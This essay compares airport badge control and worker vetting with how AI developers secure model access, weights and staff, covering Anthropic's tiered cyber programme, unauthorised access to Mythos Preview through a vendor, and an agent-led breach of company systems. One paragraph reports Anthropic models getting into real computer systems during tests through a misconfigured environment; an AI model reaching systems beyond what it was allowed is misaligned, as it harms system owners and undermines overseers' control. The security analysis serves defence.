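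Suppose an airport has 12,000 unexpired badges, all for its secured area, and 540 are missing. That is 4.5%, which is below the limit of 5%, or 600 badges. An airline then lays off some of its ground staff, and 80 of them never return their badges. TSA counts a former worker's unreturned badge as unaccounted for, even if nobody has reported it lost. The total rises to 620, or 5.2%, so the airport has to reissue all 12,000 badges.

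The result changes if the same badges cover three areas. In the table below, each badge belongs to one area, and the laid-off staff all worked in the secured area.

| Area | Badges | Missing before the layoffs | Missing after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured area | 7,000 | 300 (4.3%) | 380 (5.4%) |
| Sterile area | 4,000 | 230 (5.8%) | 230 (5.8%) |
| Air operations area | 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) | 10 (1.0%) |
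| Whole airport | 12,000 | 540 (4.5%) | 620 (5.2%) |

The airport should have reissued all 4,000 badges for the sterile area even before the layoffs, though a manager who looked only at the bottom row would think it was compliant until then. After the layoffs, it must also replace the badges for the secured area, but not those for the air operations area.

AviationPros reports that Honolulu's airport had to reissue badges to 23,000 employees in 2018, after TSA warned that it could otherwise face fines of almost $25 million. The materials cost close to $100,000, or a little over $4 a badge, not counting the hours staff spent queueing and checking documents. Under the area-by-area rule, a reissue on that scale would be compulsory only if every area had gone over the limit.

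The threshold gives employers a reason to recover old badges, but it also gives an airport at 4.9% a reason not to look hard for more missing ones. The 80 badges in the example count as missing only if the airline tells the airport about the layoffs. If it doesn't, the airport's records will still list the 80 workers as active and show 4.5% of badges missing, which is below the threshold.

### What inspectors found in 2015

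Employers' failures to tell airports that badge holders had left were common enough for inspectors to find with a simple test. In February 2015, news organisations reported that thousands of badges were missing from US airports, including more than 1,400 at Atlanta over two years. Between April and November, DHS OIG sent inspectors to 24 airports. At each airport, they picked three employers at random, asked each for a list of current staff, and compared it with the airport's list of active badges.

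As a result, airports had to deactivate 62 badges, all belonging to people who no longer worked for the employer concerned. One had lost his job in November 2014, and his badge was still active the following September. At another airport, the list included 17 former employees. Some employers had collected the badges but hadn't returned them or told the airport, which posed little danger. Others had neither collected the badges nor told the airport, so those former workers could have kept using them to open doors.

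The test covered only 72 employers (three at each of 24 airports), and inspectors chose the airports for their size, passenger numbers and location, not at random. The published report redacts how many of the 24 airports had inaccurate lists and doesn't give the number of badges checked. The results therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all US badges were in the wrong hands. The test is still strong evidence against the airports' own audits, because airports had recorded all 62 badges as valid.

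TSA's routine inspections could not have caught this, because inspectors confirmed that an airport had finished its annual audit on time and that the right official had signed it, but did not check the results. When TSA ran more demanding inspections at 317 airports in 2015, it found missing badges that the airports' audits had overlooked, and 33 areas were over the 5% limit. Some airports got back under the limit when employers found and returned old badges, while others had to rebadge everyone in the affected areas.

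Part of the problem was that some airports calculated the percentage for their areas combined, and one left out its sterile area. TSA sent two memos in June 2015 to explain the rule. When the inspectors visited airports after that, officials still disagreed about how to calculate the percentage, including some of TSA's own local staff.

The most useful remedy was the *reverse audit*, which a few airports had already adopted. The airport asks each employer for its current staff list and looks for active badges that don't belong to anyone on it. This works better than asking employers to confirm the airport's list, since a busy manager can approve a page of names without reading it. TSA agreed to share the practice, test badge controls more thoroughly and clarify the 5% rule.

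Airports can also trust the lists themselves too much. TSA's Known Crewmember programme has let pilots and flight attendants skip ordinary screening once an officer has confirmed their status against their airline's records, and a related system confirms whether a visiting pilot may ride in the cockpit. In 2024 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, disclosed a flaw in FlyCASS, a website that some small airlines used to connect to both. The flaw would have let an outsider add an invented employee to an airline's list, as the researchers showed with a test entry. They told the Department of Homeland Security in April, and by May the site was no longer connected to the crew systems. TSA said that it did not rely solely on this database and had other ways to verify crew members.

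If so, the flaw was less serious than it first looked. But most of the badge rules would not have exposed the invented employee. Nobody had lost a badge or left a job, and the 5% count would not have changed. A reverse audit against the airline's payroll could have found him, because he would have been on only one of the two lists.

### Keys, seats and workspaces

Anthropic now sets rules of this sort for customers who use its models with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, which organisations enter after an identity check and an application. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software. Red Team Access is for testers who break into systems with the owner's permission, and Specialized Access is for those who do the same to critical infrastructure such as power grids.

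| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Login** | Multi-factor; phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
| **API keys in the developer console** | Must expire within seven days; banned from 15 December 2026 | Turned off | Turned off |
| **Computers** | No stated rule | Controlled by the organisation | Managed, with malware protection |

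*Multi-factor* login requires something besides a password, often a code from a phone. A thief can get around it with a fake login page that collects both and passes them to the real site. *Phishing-resistant* login prevents this by using a device that checks the site's address and won't respond to a fake one. The closest airport equivalent is a badge that works only for the person pictured on it.

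Expiry limits the damage from a stolen API key. If a key lasts seven days and a thief takes it at a random moment, he can use it for three and a half days on average and seven at most. Airports may leave two years between badge renewals, and one of the former workers in the 2015 inspection had an active badge for about ten months. A developer can make keys expire much sooner because replacing them is easy and software can do it overnight. A customer with seven-day keys is like an airport that reissues every badge weekly, so there is little need for anything like the 5% rule. A cancelled key also can't be used to get past a visual check, as a cancelled badge can.

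Keys that expire quickly don't help much against an intruder already inside the customer's network, who can steal each new key as it arrives. This may be one reason Anthropic is removing keys altogether. It recommends that the customer's software prove its identity to the customer's own login system and receive a temporary pass. The pass expires by itself, and employees have no long-lasting secret to paste into the wrong file.

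The limits on users are applied through *workspaces*, compartments of a customer's account with their own members. An administrator must create a workspace or choose an existing one other than the default, add only the people who should have the extra capability, and switch the programme on there. Anthropic advises customers with more than one tier to keep each in its own workspace, so that the few people with Specialized Access don't share a workspace with the rest of the security team. For the two higher tiers, customers may add only members of the team they named in the application. Airports similarly distinguish between access to an entire secured area and access to part of it.

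If an organisation goes over its limit, all its assigned workspaces lose access until it is back under, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. Administrators count towards the limit whether or not they do any testing. A firm with 73 testers and two administrators is exactly at the Red Team limit, and if it promotes one more colleague to administrator, all 75 people lose access. That seems harsh, but administrators can add members, and a firm will probably appoint fewer administrators if they count towards the limit. The penalty is also much easier to apply than a reissue at an airport, because the console counts the seats itself and doesn't depend on an employer to report honestly.

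Other rules depend on honesty, because organisations *attest*, or declare, that they use their own devices, control outgoing network traffic and run background checks on staff. A firm that made a false declaration might pass for some time, just as airports passed TSA's inspections by producing a signed audit. A seat count covers only accounts, so it can't show that a tester has left the company or handed his laptop to a friend. A reverse audit would carry over well from aviation. The developer, or an auditor acting for it, could ask for the firm's current staff list and compare it with the members of the workspace.

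Smaller customers get looser controls. On Anthropic's Team plan, the programme applies to every user in the organisation, and an administrator cannot restrict it to some of them. This is like making the whole terminal a secured area and giving everyone in it a badge. This arrangement is tolerable only because the Team plan is limited to Defense Access, the lowest tier, which permits the least dangerous work.

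The programme also has something like an escort rule. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access on behalf of clients. Under a *managed service*, the firm's own staff operate the model, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that would let customers prompt the model themselves.

Challenging strangers is the hardest airport practice to reproduce. Although a mechanic can spot an unfamiliar face beside an aircraft, nobody in a workspace can see who is using a colleague's login. The developer has to look for odd patterns of use instead, and may not notice them quickly.

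### Getting in through a supplier

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. About a dozen launch partners and around 40 other organisations could use it for defensive work. A handful of people in a private online forum also got access on the day of the announcement, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed two weeks later.

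The group that gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model got in without having to defeat the company's main defences. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access through that job. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group then guessed where the model was, with help from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another AI company. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (IANS, 2026), a note from a security advisory firm, describes the techniques as ordinary and well known.

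Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond that vendor. The group told reporters it was curious and had not used the model for attacks. Even if all of this is true, the people in the forum had the capability that the restricted release was meant to keep from outsiders. Neither the vendor nor Anthropic had cut off their access by the time they gave Bloomberg a live demonstration.

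In airport terms, a contractor with a genuine badge for one part of the site seems to have found that it also opened a door nobody had told him about. Keeping a door's location quiet does little to secure it, because people who work nearby learn the building's layout. The right rule here would have been the one for secured areas, which requires the entry system to check whether a person may enter that particular area, however he found it.

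David Lindner, a security executive at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He reckoned that thousands of people across the approved companies had access. A rough calculation supports him. If each of 50 organisations had a 2% chance of letting someone in during a year, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The 2% is invented, but small risks at many careful organisations can add up to a large one. Lindner also inferred that China must already have breached the model. That doesn't follow, since the group that got in had a friend on the inside, which a foreign intelligence service may have lacked.

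Airports face the same problem when an airline or another tenant runs part of the site. Federal rules let the tenant take over security for an area only under a written agreement that TSA has approved. TSA must find that the tenant is able and willing to do the work, and one company must take sole responsibility, so that two companies cannot blame each other. The agreement must include a map, the measures the tenant will take, how the airport will monitor and audit them, the financial penalties for failure, the grounds for ending the arrangement, and a promise to tell the airport immediately if conditions change. If the tenant breaks the rules, the airport avoids blame only if it took every measure in its own programme to make the tenant comply.

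Nearly all of this could go into a contract between an AI developer and a supplier that hosts or tests its models. In place of the map, the contract would list every place where the supplier can reach a restricted model. That list might have exposed the route the forum members took, if it had been up to date on launch day.

Suppliers were also involved in a different kind of failure that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during tests run without cyber safeguards. Somebody had misconfigured an outside company's test environment, leaving the models connected to the internet. Nobody was misusing the models, and Anthropic blames the models' behaviour as well as its own operational security. But the incidents and the April access had the same weak point, an environment that another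 company ran on Anthropic's behalf.

### Guarding the weights

The machines that store a model's weights are an AI company's closest equivalent to an airport's secured area, because a thief who copies the weights can use the model without the company's API keys, seats or workspaces.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, contains the best-known scale for judging this protection. It lists 38 ways of stealing weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' highest-priority operations. The RAND team thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time without government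 help.

A security level defined by the attackers it should stop gets harder to maintain as attackers improve. The Next Web reports that before Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners, it found that engineers with no formal security training could ask the model in the evening for ways to break into software and have working ones by morning. An amateur with such a model may be able to do what RAND expected of a professional. Controls that justified a claim to level 2 or 3 in 2024 might not justify it now, even if the company has kept them all in place. RAND's levels are best read as a ranking of attackers, and the controls needed for each level may change.

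The RAND team mainly recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people reach them and hardening the software used to access them. Airports do much the same when they reduce the number of gates and badges. Another measure, which has no close equivalent in aviation, is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This works because the file is so large. A model with a trillion numbers at one byte each takes up a terabyte. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to get it all out. Ordinary answers to users are so small that the limit hardly affects them. The thief might still succeed, but would have to stay hidden for much longer.

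Anthropic announced an early version of this limit in May 2025, among more than 100 controls for a new class of model. Another required a second person to authorise access to the weights. The company aimed these controls at attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It did not claim they would stop state hackers who had singled it out, or the most sophisticated insiders, so they fell short of level 4 on RAND's scale.

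A hack in October 2026 tested how well Anthropic separates its zones. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, set its AI agents to work on Anthropic under a scheme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents got in through business software that Anthropic used. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), from a Chinese news site drawing on the *Washington Post*, says this took them less than 12 hours. They reached meeting notes, salary details and staff chats about advanced models.

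Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that it had not reached its models' weights or code, or customers' conversations with them. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off access that day. The two sides disagree about almost everything else. Cathedral called the result a wake-up call for American companies, while Anthropic accused it of exaggerating, breaking the scheme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done.

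Anthropic and Cathedral each have an interest in their own version, and Cathedral sells protection against this sort of attack. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the boundary around the weights held or was never tested, as if an intruder at an airport had reached the offices but not the aircraft. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft for the *Post* and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that outside applications connected to company systems are a risk everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. The staff chats may matter more than the salary details, because the people who reached Mythos Preview in April had also started with leaked information about how Anthropic arranges its systems.

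## Vetting employees before they get access

A card reader can only check whether a badge is valid, so somebody has to decide beforehand who should have one. US airports have had to check workers' backgrounds since 1985, and they now rely mainly on government records. Auditors have repeatedly found people the checks missed. AI developers also vet their staff, but they can see far fewer records than airports.

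### From application to badge

An applicant for a baggage handling job must first prove their identity. The examiner must judge whether the applicant's two identity documents are genuine and whether they belong to the applicant. Beckman reports that border officers at major US airports have noticed more impostors with genuine documents as security features have improved. Comparing the applicant's face with the photograph may therefore matter more than knowing what a real passport looks like.

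The airport also checks that the employee is allowed to work in the United States. If she was born abroad, TSA looks up her immigration status in a federal database.

An applicant who lies in her declaration about past convictions can be fined or imprisoned. The airport sends her fingerprints to TSA through an approved contractor, and TSA passes them to the FBI. The FBI sends her criminal record back through TSA to the airport, which decides whether it disqualifies her.

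eCFR's *Fingerprint-based criminal history records checks (CHRC)*, the rule for airlines, lists 28 disqualifying crimes, and airports follow a parallel rule. Some are aviation crimes, such as hijacking or taking a weapon aboard an aircraft. Others are serious crimes of any kind, including murder, espionage and kidnapping. The list also covers many felonies (crimes usually punishable by more than a year in prison), such as theft, fraud and bribery.

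The rule bars an applicant if, in the ten years before she applied, a court convicted her of one of these crimes or found her not guilty of one by reason of insanity. An arrest alone does not bar her, but the airport must find out how the case ended before it gives her a badge.

The ten years run from the conviction, so someone can spend most of them in prison and still pass. For example, the rule would not bar a man who was convicted of armed robbery in 2014, left prison in 2025 and applied for a badge in late 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *America's Airports* (2017), an airport security official raised this problem with congressional staff and said such a check could come back clean. The FBI record should still show the robbery, though, and the airport could refuse him under a stricter policy of its own, but federal law would not require it to. TSA's rule for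 port workers addresses this by also counting the time since release.

In 2016 Congress told TSA to propose a 15-year window and an updated list of crimes. The rule still had a ten-year window in July 2026.

The last check is for links to terrorism. TSA's computers compare the applicant's name, address, passport number and other details with an extract from the government's watchlist and score any possible match. An analyst reviews the match, and if it looks real, investigators consult other agencies before TSA tells the airport what to do. DHS OIG's *TSA Can Improve Aviation Worker Vetting* (2015) notes that another agency may ask TSA not to refuse a badge because a refusal could affect an open investigation, so a suspect can get a badge even after the check has identified them. TSA repeats the comparison for every existing worker whenever the watchlist changes, sometimes many times a day.

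### Why references gave way to fingerprints

For most of the 1990s, US airports relied on applicants' own accounts of their work history. In 1992 the FAA, which was responsible for aviation security before TSA, proposed fingerprinting everyone with unescorted access. It received more than 270 written comments, and the overwhelming majority opposed the plan.

It settled for a cheaper method, which FAA's *Unescorted Access Privilege* (1995) sets out. Applicants listed ten years of jobs, and the employer verified the last five. The FBI checked an applicant's fingerprints only if this turned up one of four warning signs:

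- a gap of 12 months or more that the applicant could not explain
- statements that nobody could substantiate
- significant inconsistencies between the application and what the employer learned
- information that suggested a disqualifying conviction

The FAA reasoned that someone who had been in prison for a serious crime would have a gap in their employment history. One commenter objected that a person could serve less than 12 months for a disqualifying crime, or plead guilty to a lesser one. The FAA exempted people who already had access, partly because verifying their histories would have cost $5.4 million. It also expected many of them to leave soon, since staff turnover was high.

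The method failed because applicants could lie about the gaps in their employment history. FAA's *Criminal History Records Checks* (2001) describes a review of hundreds of these investigations. In many, companies had accepted the word of a friend or relative for the missing months. In several others, the applicant appeared to have invented a job and found an accomplice to confirm it. An audit in October 2001 also found current employees with disqualifying convictions. In at least one case the employer seemed to have done everything properly and found no warning sign.

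In 2000 Congress ordered fingerprint checks for new applicants at the largest airports. In December 2001 the FAA extended them to everyone, including existing staff, who had to pass within a year. Neither rule would have stopped the hijackers of 11 September, who boarded as passengers, but the FAA argued that the organisation behind the attacks had probably tried, or would try, to place people in airport jobs.

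Even then, each worker needed only one criminal record check. TSA's *Recordkeeping Requirements for Criminal History Record Checks* (2025) explains that TSA later required a new check every two years, and then enrolment in *Rap Back*, an FBI service that reports new entries on a person's criminal record.

When an airport submits the baggage handler's fingerprints, it asks the FBI to search its records and keep her prints. If police arrest her a year later and take her prints again, the FBI can match the two sets and notify the airport. Notices also cover warrants, court outcomes and changes to the sex offender register. Her subscription to these notices lasts up to two years, and the airport can renew it. The airport must cancel within five business days of learning that her subscription is no longer needed.

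TSA made the service compulsory for airports in March 2022 and gave airlines until March 2024 to enrol their workers. Before that, airports depended on workers to report their own convictions within 24 hours. Workers must still report them, although they can lose their jobs for doing so.

Beckman's account shows some gaps. A notice may arrive weeks or months after an arrest. It goes only to the organisation that holds the subscription, so an airport that relies on an airline's certificate has to wait for the airline to pass it on. Some people's fingerprints are too poor for the system to classify, and airports must repeatedly check their names instead.

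### European and international rules

ICAO's Annex 17 requires States to complete background checks on people before they get unescorted access to a security restricted area, carry out security controls or see sensitive security information. States must repeat the checks and immediately withdraw access from anyone they find unsuitable. Each State decides how often to repeat the checks and most of what they cover.

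The European Union's main aviation security regulation, Implementing Regulation 2015/1998, sets two levels of background check. Anyone who needs an airport identity card for a security restricted area must pass an *enhanced* check. A *standard* check may be enough for some other jobs, such as handling cargo that has already passed its security controls, if the national authority agrees.

| | United States | EU enhanced | EU standard | ICAO |
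|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal record** | 28 listed crimes, last ten years | Every country of residence, at least the last five years | As for enhanced | Required, with no set period |
| **Past** | Employment history for the secured area | Jobs, education and gaps, at least the last five years | As for enhanced | Previous experience |
| **Intelligence** | Terrorist watchlist | Anything national authorities hold and consider relevant | None | Other relevant security information |
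| **Repeat** | Continuous notices | Continuous review, or every 12 months | Continuous review, or every three years | At intervals the State sets |

EU background checks cover half as many years as US checks but more countries. The FAA acknowledged in 1995 that FBI records normally include only arrests and convictions in the United States, so a man who moved from Lyon to Boston last year will probably have a clean record there whatever he did in France. If he had moved to Dublin instead, the check would have to cover his French record. Checking foreign records still depends on the other country keeping good records and answering the request, and some countries do neither.

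### What the audits found

The best-known audit of US vetting tested whether TSA was missing people with links to terrorism. The inspector general's office asked the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps the government's classified database of terrorist identities, to compare that database with the records of more than 900,000 airport workers. The office excluded people with inactive badges or no access to secured areas. The comparison revealed 73 workers with terrorism-related codes whom TSA had not identified. They worked for airlines, airport vendors and other firms.

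The 73 missed cases amount to about one worker in 12,000, but they outnumber the 58 badges that TSA had ordered airports to refuse or revoke over terrorism links since 2003. The auditors still concluded that TSA's matching was generally effective. TSA had missed the 73 because the government's rules on sharing watchlist information kept certain codes out of the extract it received, so its computers did not have those names to match.

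Roth (2016), in *Securing Our Skies*, told Congress that TSA had reviewed all 73 workers and decided that none threatened transport security. TSA was judging its own misses, so it had a reason to be reassuring. It could still be right, because a code in an intelligence database may reflect only a weak connection and doesn't prove that someone is a terrorist. By January 2016 TSA had satisfied the auditors that it had fixed the problem. The audit still shows that officials had cleared these workers without seeing information that the government already held.

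The same audit found worse problems in the less dramatic checks:

- **Criminal records.** Airports made the decisions and rarely recorded them electronically. TSA's annual inspections covered as few as 1% of workers' applications, often from photocopies, which make forgeries hard to spot.
- **Right to work.** TSA had refused badges to more than 4,800 people who could not prove their immigration status, after airports had already cleared them to work.
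- **Missing data.** About 87,000 active workers had no Social Security number on file, though TSA considered the number a strong way to match people. Some 1,500 records had first names of one or two letters. A few of these may have been real names, such as Bo or Jo, but more than 300 consisted of a single letter.

TSA could not legally demand Social Security numbers from applicants, and ten years later it was still working on the problem. *Security Policy Alert* (2026), from the US association of airport executives (AAAE), describes a TSA proposal to have applicants consent to the government verifying their numbers.

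An audit in November 2026 found a more basic failure. TSA had not enforced its own rules at about 20 airports, according to *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026). Some workers kept active badges for months after TSA had sent notices disqualifying them. One badge stayed active for 177 days, and no airport or airline received a fine, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *TSA Let Uncleared Airport Workers Access Secure Areas, Watchdog Finds* (2026).

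TSA had made the right decision but the badges still worked, so better databases would not have helped here. The remedy is to connect the vetting and badge systems so that a badge cannot open a door until the clearance arrives, and stops working when a disqualifying notice arrives. An AI developer can do this more easily than most airports, since the same software can hold an employee's vetting status and control what she can access.

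### What a record check cannot find

A criminal record check finds people who have already been convicted under a name or fingerprint that the authorities can match. It will miss a first-time offender, however dangerous. Commenters on a draft of the 1995 rule opposed any record check, arguing that nobody with both unescorted access and one of the listed convictions had committed a documented terrorist act. The FAA agreed that US aviation had seen no serious security incident directly related to such a conviction.

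Its defence was that a criminal might help an attacker without knowing it. A worker with a history of drug dealing might agree to put a package of drugs on an aircraft, and the package might contain a bomb. The scenario is plausible. In 2014, smugglers with inside help moved 153 firearms on 17 Delta flights between Atlanta and New York. This is a reason to check for crimes that suggest a person would break the rules for money. It gives little reason to think such checks would find committed terrorists, who may have taken care to stay out of trouble.

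Vetting can also miss false identities. If an applicant uses someone else's name and documents, a search by name will return the other person's history. Fingerprints help only if the impostor's own prints are already on file. Someone who has committed no crimes, or only crimes abroad, will pass under a real or a false name.

A clean record also doesn't show what a person will do after getting a badge. One man who cleaned and refuelled aircraft at Minneapolis airport later went to fight for the Islamic State group.

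### Why most flagged workers are innocent

Airports could try to identify dangerous people who have no convictions from weaker signs, such as debts, foreign contacts or angry posts online. This is difficult because dangerous workers are very rare. The figures that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose 1.4 million people work at a country's airports and 14 of them are dangerous. A check that flags half of the dangerous workers and 1% of everyone else would find 7 dangerous workers, miss the other 7, and wrongly flag about 14,000 innocent people. Only about one in 2,000 flagged workers would be dangerous, even though the check correctly clears 99% of innocent workers. At four hours per case, investigating everyone flagged would take about 30 people a full year.

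A second check reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The table applies when the second check is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Who gets flagged | Dangerous workers found, on average | Innocent workers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone the first check flags | 7 | About 14,000 |
| Anyone either check flags | 10.5 | About 27,900 |
| Only people both checks flag | 3.5 | About 140 |

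An airport that refused everyone on the first list would harm a great many innocent people to catch seven. It makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason to investigate further, as TSA does when an analyst reviews a watchlist match found by a computer. Even then, an investigator who has cleared 1,999 people in a row may check the next one less carefully.

A person flagged by a check is more likely to be a real threat when the group is small and attackers have a strong reason to join it. Suppose 200 people at an AI company can copy its model weights, and one of them works for a foreign intelligence service. The same check would have an even chance of finding the spy and would flag about two innocent colleagues. Across many such companies, one in five flagged people would be a spy. An intrusive check is therefore much easier to justify for those 200 people than for all employees.

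### Fairness and appeals

Checking applicants against the US list of crimes avoids some of these errors because the result depends on whether a court convicted the applicant of a listed crime within a set period, not on a prediction of whether she is dangerous. She can read the list before she applies, and if the FBI's record is wrong, she can prove it.

The rule gives an applicant a way to correct her criminal record. Before refusing her access, the airline or airport must tell her that the record contains a disqualifying offence and give her a copy of the record if she asks. She then has 30 days to say that she intends to correct it, and she can raise the matter with the FBI or the local authority that supplied the information. The employer may use the record only to decide on access and must keep it confidential.

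This lets her correct a mistake but not argue that she has changed. Airport associations, commenting on a draft of the 1995 rule, complained that the law assumed rehabilitation would "magically" occur after ten years and gave no credit for it before then. The FAA replied that Congress had left it no discretion. For port workers, by contrast, TSA can waive some disqualifying crimes if the applicant shows that she is no longer a risk.

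Watchlist decisions are harder to challenge because much of the information behind them is classified, and applicants can't correct records they aren't allowed to see.

Many of the airport and airline staff whom Beckman consulted wanted a longer list and a longer window, and some airports already go beyond the federal minimum. The argument for a narrow list is that each added crime excludes people who would have done the job honestly, and there is little evidence that it would stop an attack. A longer list also gives officials more to check, and the audits suggest that they already struggle with the current one. Crimes involving bribery, smuggling, weapons or false documents are clearly relevant to a job beside an aircraft, but the list includes felony convictions for simple drug possession, which is much less relevant.

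### Staff vetting at AI developers

AI companies have already lost secrets to their own employees. The clearest case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. Prosecutors said from 2022 he copied material about Google's AI computing systems into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He took more than a thousand files while secretly working with two technology companies in China. A colleague once scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was there while he was in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

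In another case, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

Vetting before hiring would probably not have stopped either man. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they had criminal records, and Ding began copying files about three years after he joined. Stopping such people depends mostly on controls that apply after hiring.

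Vetting has a better chance against people who lie to get the job. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to resist cyberattacks, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity and an altered photograph. He had passed four video interviews, a reference check and a background check, which came back clean because it covered the real owner of the name. When his new laptop arrived, it began loading malicious software almost at once. KnowBe4's security staff noticed within the hour and said he had not reached any of the company's data.

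An airport would have required him to bring his documents to the badge office in person and give his fingerprints. The fingerprints might have revealed nothing, but for the in-person visit he would have had to find someone in the United States to impersonate the man in the documents. An AI developer that hires remotely can cheaply do the same by requiring new staff to show their identity documents in person before they receive a laptop or a login.

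The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, includes background checks among its measures against insiders. The checks cover employees and contractors who can read or change the weights of unreleased models, or who might reasonably gain that ability, as well as people who can reach the systems that control access to the weights. Companies that sign the code may use other measures if these achieve the same goals. Like ICAO, the code selects people by what they can reach. Its coverage of contractors is relevant because one helped outsiders reach Anthropic's restricted model in April 2026. But the code does not specify which findings disqualify someone or how far back to look, so two companies could follow it and run very different checks.

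AI developers publish little about how they vet staff. Mitch and colleagues cite press reports that some AI companies had begun vetting staff to prevent theft, but found few details. Anthropic was unusually open about the limits of its defences. It did not claim that its May 2025 controls would stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who already had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Careful vetting matters most for these staff, because Anthropic was acknowledging that its other controls might not stop them.

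A private employer can check much of an applicant's background without government records. It can confirm degrees and past jobs by calling the university or former employer on a number it has looked up itself, which defeats the kind of false references that fooled airports in the 1990s. It can search public company registers for businesses the applicant has not mentioned, and ask her to declare outside work and foreign funding. With her consent, it can also pay a screening company to look for criminal convictions. These companies mostly search court records by name, so they can confuse people who share a name and will miss anyone using a false name.

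An AI company ordinarily cannot send fingerprints to the FBI, search the terrorist watchlist or ask an intelligence agency about a candidate. Privacy and employment law set further limits. California forbids most employers to ask about criminal history on an initial job application. In the EU, a company generally needs specific legal authority to handle data on criminal convictions, which could make the code's background checks shallow in some countries.

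The missing government records matter more to an AI developer than to most employers, because the threat it fears most is a foreign intelligence service. A spy will usually have a clean criminal record and a real degree. If anyone knows that the spy works for a foreign intelligence service, it is probably a government.

Mitch and colleagues propose that the US government help companies vet employees. Officials could give security clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, but only to US citizens. They could carry out narrower investigations, for example into links with foreign intelligence, and leave the hiring decision to the company. Or a company could submit names for a check against government databases and receive a pass or fail. Chemical plants once had to screen workers against the terrorist watchlist, and this identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

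Each option has drawbacks. The agency that handles federal clearances already has a backlog, and the narrower investigations would need new legal authority. AI research depends heavily on people born abroad, whom a strict system could exclude or drive away. A pass-or-fail answer would protect secret sources, but a rejected researcher would not know what to dispute.

Another of their models is the card that TSA issues to port workers. A separate audit of that programme (DHS OIG, 2016) found that TSA did not monitor its techniques for detecting fraud, lacked important quality checks and might issue cards despite questionable circumstances. An AI company might put too much trust in a pass issued by a similar system.

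A government check is worth having for the few people who can copy model weights, disable safeguards or approve other people's access. The company should also finish its own checks on these people before granting them any permissions. For the rest of the staff, confirming identity in person and verifying past jobs would catch most of what vetting can realistically find.

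## Vetting outsiders who ask for a dangerous capability

A flight school cannot take back what it has taught, unlike an airport, which can cancel a badge. This makes flight training the part of aviation most like selling access to a model that can break into computers. In both cases an outsider pays for a capability that most buyers will use honestly, and the seller has to decide beforehand whether to trust each buyer. An AI developer can at least cut off a customer later, but the customer keeps any attack tools the model has already written.

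### How the September 11 pilots learned to fly

The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the attacks, described in its 2004 report how the four hijackers who flew the planes had trained. Mohamed Atta, Marwan al-Shehhi and Ziad Jarrah started at flight schools in Venice, Florida, in the summer of 2000. Atta and al-Shehhi had commercial pilot licences by the end of the year, and all three paid for sessions in airliner simulators. The fourth pilot, Hani Hanjour, had held a US commercial licence since 1999. When he trained on a Boeing 737 simulator in Arizona in early 2001, an instructor found his work well below standard and discouraged him from continuing, but he finished the course.

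The four men trained under their own names, and their schools had no duty to ask the government whether a foreign student was dangerous. The immigration service approved applications from Atta and al-Shehhi for student status. The paperwork reached their school in March 2002, six months after they died.

Staff at another school did raise the alarm about a student. In August 2001 Zacarias Moussaoui, who later pleaded guilty to conspiring with al-Qaeda, paid for time on a Boeing 747 simulator in Minnesota although he had never earned a pilot's licence. The staff called the FBI, which arrested him on an immigration charge. They were suspicious because his skill didn't match what he wanted to learn, a mismatch that a passport check would not have shown.

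### What US flight schools must do now

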